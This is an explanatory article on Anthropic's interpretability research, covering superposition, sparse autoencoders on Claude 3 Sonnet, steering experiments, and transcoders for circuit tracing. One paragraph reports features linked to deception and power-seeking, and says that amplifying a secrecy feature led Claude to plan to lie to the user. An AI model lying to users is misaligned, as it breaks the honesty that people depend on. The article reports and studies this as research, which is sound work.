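# Anthropic's move from residual-stream sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

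## Features, circuits and the parts of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Between October 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team changed the basic unit in which it describes a model. The earlier unit was a component that helps to reconstruct the activations (the internal numbers) at one place in the network. The later unit is a component that helps to predict what the network's layers compute. The team calls both "features", and understanding the difference requires knowing how the network is laid out.

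### How a transformer processes a prompt

Claude and other large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied). It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position in the text. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them.

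The running total at each position is the residual stream. Since blocks only ever add to it, its final value is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention blocks + outputs of all MLP blocks

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher next-token probability to tokens with higher logits.

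The residual stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers. What a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so layer 3 can pass information directly to layer 30. Many neurons share this channel. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. The stream's coordinates are also arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Any meaning must therefore be sought in directions in the space rather than in individual coordinates.

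Attention blocks move information from one position to another. Each contains a number of heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately, and what a head does splits cleanly into two parts. The query-key part (QK) determines where the head looks. Every position produces a query and a key, and the match between the query at position *i* and the key at an earlier position *j* sets the share of attention, A(*i*, *j*), that *i* gives to *j*. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head copies once it looks there. The head multiplies the vector at position *j* by a fixed matrix and adds the result at position *i*:

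head output at *i* = sum over *j* of A(*i*, *j*) × W_OV × (vector at *j*)

An induction head, the best-known discovery of the 2021 paper, uses both parts. Suppose a story has already contained "Mr Dursley" and the word "Mr" comes up again. At every position, a head in the first layer has recorded which token came just before. The induction head, one layer later, uses its QK part to match the current "Mr" against those records, so it attends to "Dursley", the token that followed "Mr" last time. Its OV part then raises the logit for "Dursley". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that such heads work even on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which don't help.

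The split between the QK and OV parts limits what a single head can do. A head that makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" likelier, because the OV part depends only on "keep", not on "in" or "at". The split also makes the model easier to study. Researchers can run the model once, record where every head attended, and run it again with those attention patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention blocks, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) still freeze attention in this way in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of its newer method. They accept that their graphs capture the OV part and leave out the QK part, so a reader can trace what information reached a position but not why a head attended to the position it came from.

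MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each neuron measures how far the residual stream points in one particular direction, applies a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative values into zero) and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the stream. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the 2021 paper dealt almost entirely with models that had none, because Anthropic's researchers had made much less progress in understanding them. The clearest way forward, they wrote, "would require individually interpretable neurons", and they had found few.

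### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons were a reasonable place to start because the nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. This distinguishes neurons from the coordinates of the residual stream and creates some pressure during training for concepts to line up with individual neurons. In image models, they often do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at the AI company OpenAI, examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a given angle and others that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog faces.

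They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The three have no visible feature in common, and when the researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret, partly because the possible connections between concepts multiply. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter. The problem looks worse in language models than in image models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models.

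InceptionV1 also offers evidence about why polysemantic neurons form. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network already had a neuron for cars, so the mixing is hard to explain as a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two seldom appear together.

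Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons and is nearly perpendicular to the others. The overlap between directions can be small because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

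A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Three arrows, 120 degrees apart, represent the concepts that a text is in French, that it is about law and that it is about music. French is at (1, 0), law at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). A text is stored as the sum of the arrows for the concepts present in it. Reading a concept back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow, then applying ReLU.

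| Concepts present | Stored vector | Raw readings (French, law, music) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the first row are interference, which means that a text unrelated to law still changes the reading for law. When only one concept is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the concept is recovered perfectly. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and nothing is recovered. The scheme works better when concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of them contains more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, more than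 half of the texts that contain any concept are recovered incorrectly. The example also shows polysemanticity. If the two coordinates are neurons, the first changes with all three concepts and the second with both law and music, so neither neuron represents a single concept, although each arrow does.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They built small networks that compress a vector *x* of artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*), where each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction and *b* is a learned offset. One network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite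 directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension. Without the ReLU, superposition never reduces the reconstruction error, because negative interference then adds as much error as positive interference.

This proves that superposition can happen. It is much weaker evidence about Claude, because the experimenters built sparse, separate features into the data, whereas nobody knows in advance what a language model's features are or whether they are separate at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

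### Features first, then circuits

*Zoom In* made three claims that set out the research program this work belongs to. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions (sometimes a single neuron, sometimes a combination of neurons), and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, subgraphs of the network that can be studied just as rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

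Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the third of which was badly wrong, and thought it useful to state a strong position even at the risk of a similar error. They had seven separate lines of argument for curve detectors. In the most persuasive, they worked out how earlier line and curve neurons combine to detect a curve, then set the weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is good evidence for the first two claims, but only for one family of simple visual features. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other low-level features had turned up in several image models, but they had not yet done the comparative work to go further. They thought circuits research could continue if universality failed, but would be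 confined to a handful of important models.

A two-step plan follows from the first two claims, which is to identify the features and then describe how they interact to produce the output. Ameisen and colleagues still described this as their team's approach in 2025. Superposition complicates both steps. In the second, two features whose directions happen to overlap will appear connected in the weights, whether or not the model uses the connection. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, and they write that avoiding it was the main reason the team turned to tracing one prompt at a time.

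The first step suffers more, because if concepts lie along directions that don't match individual neurons, researchers need another tool to find them, and in 2021 Anthropic had none. Chris Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the analysis of attention heads therefore had to rely on properties of whole matrices. He restated that analysis in terms of features. The OV part of a copying head turns a feature for "X is here" into a feature for "say X", and a previous-token head turns it into "the last token was X". This description is much easier to follow, and the heads and mechanisms are the same, so in at least this case changing the unit of analysis preserved the earlier finding.

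Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. Defining it as any function of the input seemed too loose, and defining it as a property humans can understand seemed too narrow, since a model might use concepts we lack. They settled provisionally on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular and warned against committing to any definition early, citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos in a footnote on how often research has to revise its definitions. Their definition gives no procedure for finding features in a particular model, so in practice what counts as a feature depends in large part on the extraction tool.

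In 2023 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a set of activations from a few active components. By March 2025 it was using cross-layer transcoders, whose components read the residual stream at one layer and predict the outputs of MLP blocks at that layer and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues say the word "feature" suits a transcoder's components better than the directions an autoencoder learns, because the word implies a role in computation. They also expect researchers to develop better methods than theirs.

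The team changed what it counts as a feature within about eighteen months, and expects to do so again. The newer features may give a sharper view of structure that the older ones had already picked out, in which case most of what researchers learned with autoencoders still stands. Or each tool may divide the model up in its own way, so that a catalogue of features made in 2024 reflects autoencoders as much as Claude. Anyone who wants to base a safety claim on a feature, or who believes that interpretability now has a settled method for others to apply, needs to know which is true.

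## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet (2023 to 2024)

Anthropic's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn to reconstruct activations recorded from a trained language model. The team reported most of its SAE work in two papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied SAEs to a tiny one-layer model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

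### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes one number for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The vector *e*ᵢ is the direction that the feature responds to, and *b*ᵢ is a learned offset. The ReLU keeps the feature at zero unless *x* points far enough in that direction. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each active feature by an output direction *d*ᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector *c*:

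*x̂* = *c* + sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these values to minimize the following loss, averaged over a very large sample of activation vectors:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, to which every active feature adds. An SAE usually has many more features than *x* has dimensions, so without the penalty it could rebuild *x* perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every *d*ᵢ at 1, which reduces the penalty to λ times the sum of the activations. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making *f*ᵢ tiny and *d*ᵢ long.

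The constant λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. In its April 2024 research updates, Anthropic reported what happened when the team varied it for an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| λ | Features active per token | Normalized reconstruction error | Share of the model's prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
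| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

The last column measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. No row has the correct value of λ, so the team chose the value that seemed to give the most useful features.

The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature activations, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose that *x* lies exactly along one feature's direction and has length 1. If the SAE gives that feature the activation *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of the true value of 1. Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

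The sparsity penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the stored vector for a text in French about law was (0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose features are the three original arrows needs two of them at full strength to rebuild that vector, for a penalty of 2λ. The vector has length 1, so an SAE with a fourth feature pointing in that direction can rebuild it using only that feature, for a penalty of λ. If such texts are common enough, training will favour a single "French law" feature, even though the vector is the sum of two separate concepts.

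Better algorithms than SAEs exist for this kind of problem, which mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning (a "dictionary" is the full set of features). Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the SAE because it can handle billions of training examples and is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP blocks. A stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access.

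### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to build models without superposition. They trained models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, could be active at once, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with the example of a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Because the loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings, training will produce such a neuron even without superposition.

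They therefore analyzed an ordinary model after training, with one attention block, one MLP block of 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The SAEs worked on the MLP activations (the neurons' outputs after the ReLU), not on the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. A one-layer model is convenient because only the final unembedding follows the MLP block, so each feature affects the logits almost linearly, and researchers can work out from the weights which tokens it makes more likely.

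One of the features Bricken and colleagues studied most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on activations, without information about how the model uses them, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they chose this feature and a few others because these were easy to check.

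To find out whether typical features were as clear, co-author Adam Jermyn scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can look clean at its strongest activations. The score, out of 14, reflected how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature promoted. Across 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. For the typical neuron, he could not come up with any hypothesis.

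This gap is large, but it comes from the ratings of one person who had worked on the project, and the sample excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active. Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, and a language model used the description to guess which tokens that feature or neuron promoted. The guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

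To test how much of the MLP block's function the interpretable features account for, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with reconstructions from the features. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides when they used 4,096 features, and 94.5% when they used 131,072. They warned against taking these percentages at face value, since there may be a great many rare features that each add very little to the total.

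Bricken and colleagues ran two checks on whether SAEs find patterns in the text rather than in the model. First, they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights, which produced features for single tokens and others they could not interpret. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point. The typical feature had a close counterpart there, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. However, more than half of his features belonged to a cluster he could not interpret, whose features were rarely active and seemed to respond to almost the same direction.

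The features also changed with the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, so finding it is a good argument for a method that doesn't require researchers to name concepts in advance.

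Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. In one of the larger dictionaries, it produced more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The sparsity penalty may be responsible for some of them, for the same reason that it favours a "French law" feature. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model itself represents some of these combinations, because a feature for "the" in physics can predict physics nouns more sharply than separate features for "the" and for physics could. They conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that larger dictionaries show it at higher resolution, but allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. Either way, the list of features from one SAE depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

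Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a post that accompanied the paper, ended with the challenge of scaling the method to frontier models. The team felt, for the first time, that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues were a little more guarded in the paper, writing that "a large chunk" of the agenda would now depend on solving a hard engineering and scaling problem. They estimated that an SAE for a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons could need about 20 billion parameters. In the same list of future work, they said they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good.

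### Claude 3 Sonnet and the move to the residual stream

Templeton and colleagues took up the scaling problem, training their SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet instead of on the activations of an MLP block. Work from 2021 had already applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of every layer of a language model, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

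Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for moving from the MLP to the residual stream in the middle of the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP block has neurons, so SAEs take less compute to train and run on it. They expected the middle of the model to contain the most interesting abstract features. They also hoped to reduce the problems caused by what they called cross-layer superposition.

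Cross-layer superposition means that a model may spread one feature over several layers. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 17 and 18 each write half of a feature for legal text. The model works just as well as if one layer had written all of it, so training does not favor putting the feature in a single layer. The output of either block contains only half the feature, so an SAE trained on that output cannot recover the whole. The residual stream after layer 18 contains the sum of the two halves, and an SAE trained there can.

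Adding layer outputs together in the residual stream helps with this problem, but it also removes information about where a feature came from. MLP activations come from one block, whereas a feature found in the middle of the residual stream might come from the layer just before, from ten layers combined, or almost directly from the input token. The SAE can't distinguish these cases.

The team trained three SAEs. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

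| Features in dictionary | Dead | Still in use (approximate) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Templeton and colleagues decided how to allocate compute using scaling laws, which let researchers predict the results of a large training run from smaller ones. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. When they chose the best combination for each amount of compute, the loss fell approximately as a power law as compute increased, and the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. This made SAE training predictable, as language model training already was. However, the scaling laws predict the loss, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether the loss measures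 what they cared about.

A concept generally had its own feature only if its frequency in the training data was above a threshold, which was slightly below one divided by the number of features still in use. Finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take around a billion features in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take far more computing power than training the model had.

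The features they did find were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another feature responds to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Claude 3 Opus could explain 100 random features significantly better than 100 random neurons. Few features simply duplicated a neuron, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

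Templeton and colleagues then tested what the features do by steering the model with them. At every token position, they split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back, and ran the rest of the model. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. With the code error feature turned up, it invented an error message for code that worked. With the same feature set to a large negative value, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the corrected code would have produced. When they turned up a feature for addition while the model was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2, it answered 3 and explained that the function adds.

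These results are strong evidence that the directions have the effects their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use, because Templeton and colleagues typically had to push features outside their natural range to get interesting results. In an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2024, Jack Lindsey stayed closer to that range. He switched off or doubled features in the four-layer model and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of similar size. He concluded that SAE features affect models' predictions significantly more than chance would explain, but called the results preliminary.

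Some features were related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and other dangers. When the team amplified a feature for secrecy, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal whether or not it would betray anyone. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

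### What a layer contains and how the model computed it

Templeton and colleagues also tried to use the features to follow the model's reasoning. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", a model has to connect Bryant to his team or city, that team or city to California, and California to its capital.

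They ranked the active features by how much each contributed to the answer. For each feature, they calculated how fast the difference between the "Sacramento" and "Albany" logits changes as the residual stream moves along *d*ᵢ, then multiplied that rate by the feature's activation. The result, called attribution, is a linear estimate of the effect of removing the feature. They also measured this effect directly, which is slower, by setting each feature to zero and recomputing the output. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8 in their case studies.

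The five features that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Looking only at the most active features would have missed them, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. When the researchers instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features hardly did. The method was therefore probably not just picking out everything related to Bryant.

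The experiment shows that the five features are present halfway through the model and that the answer depends on them. Because all five come from the same layer, it doesn't show that they form a chain of reasoning from Bryant to the Lakers to California to Sacramento. The model could have derived California from the Lakers, from Los Angeles or directly from Bryant's name, and the experiment doesn't show which, or which layers were involved. An SAE cannot supply this information, because its features depend only on the vector *x* and would be the same however *x* was computed. The steps after the middle layer are also hidden, since attribution reduces the whole second half of the model to a single number per feature.

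Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output rather than an interesting intermediate step, and the researchers suspected that the relevant computation had happened before or after the layer they studied. SAEs at more layers would help, and early results suggested that these SAEs revealed other intermediate steps. But each SAE identifies features separately, so establishing how the features in one lead to the features in the next takes further work.

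By this point, the remaining problems no longer seemed to be mainly engineering problems. Templeton and colleagues described some of their limitations as superficial, such as training the SAEs without any chat conversations or images, but called others "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". They had no objective measure of a good dictionary, and attention heads might have their own superposition problem, which residual-stream SAEs do not address. They also considered superposition a useful but little-tested theory. Tom Henighan, who led the dictionary-learning project, had gone further in Anthropic's April 2024 updates. He compared the superposition hypothesis to the caloric theory, which wrongly held that heat is a fluid but still helped Sadi Carnot analyse heat engines. He wrote that experiments might well disprove superposition too, but that working with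 it could still be worthwhile.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also listed cross-layer superposition, in which features are spread over many layers, as a limitation. Moving to the residual stream had solved only part of the problem, because an SAE at the middle layer can't properly recover a feature that later layers help write. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they would ideally train transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input and so would describe a step of computation directly. Cross-layer superposition made this especially difficult, and in May 2024 they did not yet know how to solve the problem.

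## Transcoders and crosscoders (2024 to January 2025)

To trace a circuit, researchers have to connect features at one point in a model to features at a later point. An MLP block usually lies between them, and its neurons make the connection hard to describe. In 2024, researchers tried two changes to the SAE that make this easier. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output, and a crosscoder describes several layers with one set of features. Anthropic's 2025 method combines the two.

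### How neurons obscure the links between features

Suppose researchers train one SAE on the input to an MLP block and another on its output, and want to know how strongly an input feature affects an output feature. The effect passes through the block's neurons. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function.

The problem appears even in a single neuron that computes ReLU(*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 1), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the activations of two input features.

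| *f*₂ | Output when *f*₁ = 0 | Output when *f*₁ = 1 | Effect of raising *f*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of *f*₁ on the output depends on *f*₂, so no single number describes it. In a real block, the effect depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position, through thousands of neurons.

Researchers can still measure the effect on one particular text by changing *f*₁ and running the model again. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this isn't enough. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without activating it. Averaging over many texts gives a more general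 answer but doesn't show how much the link mattered in any one text.

Measuring effects this way is also slow, since it takes one run of the model per feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) approximated the effects instead in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, and studied how it matches verbs to subjects. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", they tracked how much more likely "are" was than "is" as the model's next word. A feature's importance was the change in this quantity when the feature took the value it had on the other prompt. They estimated the change much as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet, by multiplying the difference between the feature's two values by the slope (the rate at which the quantity responds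 to the feature). Estimating the change for all features takes two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which calculates all the slopes together.

The middle row of the table shows how this can go wrong. When *f*₁ is 1, the slope is 1, so the estimated drop in output from removing *f*₁ is 1, but the true drop is 0.5. When *f*₁ is 0, the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of adding *f*₁ is 0. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most of the model but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. In the example, the average slope along the whole path is 0.5, which matches the true drop. Averaging takes more computation, but this was practical on a small model.

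Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. As Marks and colleagues point out, the comparison somewhat favors the SAE circuits. These circuits also include error nodes, which hold whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct (between 1% and 15% of the variance), and each error node is a whole vector rather than a single number like a neuron. Removing the residual stream errors badly hurt the model's performance. The circuit they examined by hand had 86 nodes and explained only about a fifth of the performance.

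SAE circuits were still useful, because they could help people find the features that matter for a task without an exact account of how each feature leads to the next. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining.

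Another way to handle the neurons is to record which ones are active on a given text and treat that pattern as fixed. Anthropic's March 2024 updates describe work by He, Ge and colleagues that did this for a model trained to play the board game Othello. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both 1, the neuron in the example is active, and its output is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − 1. That formula is linear, so each feature's contribution is clear, but it holds only while the neuron stays active. If both features are absent, the formula gives −1, while the real neuron gives 0.

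### How a transcoder makes the links linear

A transcoder takes in the vector *x* that enters an MLP block and learns to predict the vector that comes out. It computes its prediction *ŷ* with the same equations as an SAE, so each feature again has an activation *f*ᵢ, an encoder direction *e*ᵢ and an output direction *d*ᵢ. Training minimizes a similar loss:

loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ × sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ

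A transcoder's loss is the same as an SAE's, except that the target is the block's output instead of the input *x*. A trained transcoder can therefore replace the block, acting as a much wider MLP in which few neurons are active at a time.

Like the original block, a transcoder is nonlinear, with a ReLU for every feature. But Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the sparsity penalty makes a transcoder's neurons interpretable, so each one can be a node in the circuit. Suppose that *f*₁ represents French text and *f*₂ represents law. A transcoder can learn a feature *g* = ReLU(*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 1), which is active only on French legal texts. This is the same formula as before, but the nonlinear step now happens inside a node that a person can label instead of between two nodes. Each unit of *f*₁ adds 1 to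 the sum inside *g*, whatever the value of *f*₂. The ReLU then activates *g* only if the sum is positive.

The same reasoning applies to any two transcoder features in different layers. At a single token position, feature *i* in an earlier layer contributes the following amount to the sum inside feature *j* in a later one:

contribution = *f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation *f*ᵢ the input-dependent term and the dot product the input-invariant term. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 4, feature *i* contributes 2. On a text where the feature is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the dot product is still 0.5. Researchers can calculate the dot product from the transcoders' weights without running the model. SAEs have no equivalent, because the slope between two SAE features on either side of an MLP block changes with the text.

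Features also affect features at later positions through attention heads, and this effect is linear too once researchers freeze the attention patterns. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start with one feature and find its largest contributors, then find the largest contributors to those, discarding the rest at each step.

Two features can have a large dot product even if the model doesn't use the link between them, because superposition causes accidental overlaps and the features might never be active in the same text. The input-invariant terms are best treated as a list of possible links, which activations on real texts narrow down.

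### What the 2024 experiments found

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters) and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They first checked whether transcoder features are as easy to interpret as SAE features. They took 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model, shuffled them, and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which kind it was.

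| Judgement | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features of each kind, a difference of three could easily be chance. A larger difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to one particular token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder features.

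For a given number of active features, all three models also predicted text at least as well with transcoders as with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues caution that they had chosen the learning rate to suit transcoders, and that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed them. At this stage, the results supported the modest claim that researchers could have linear links between features without giving up accuracy or clarity.

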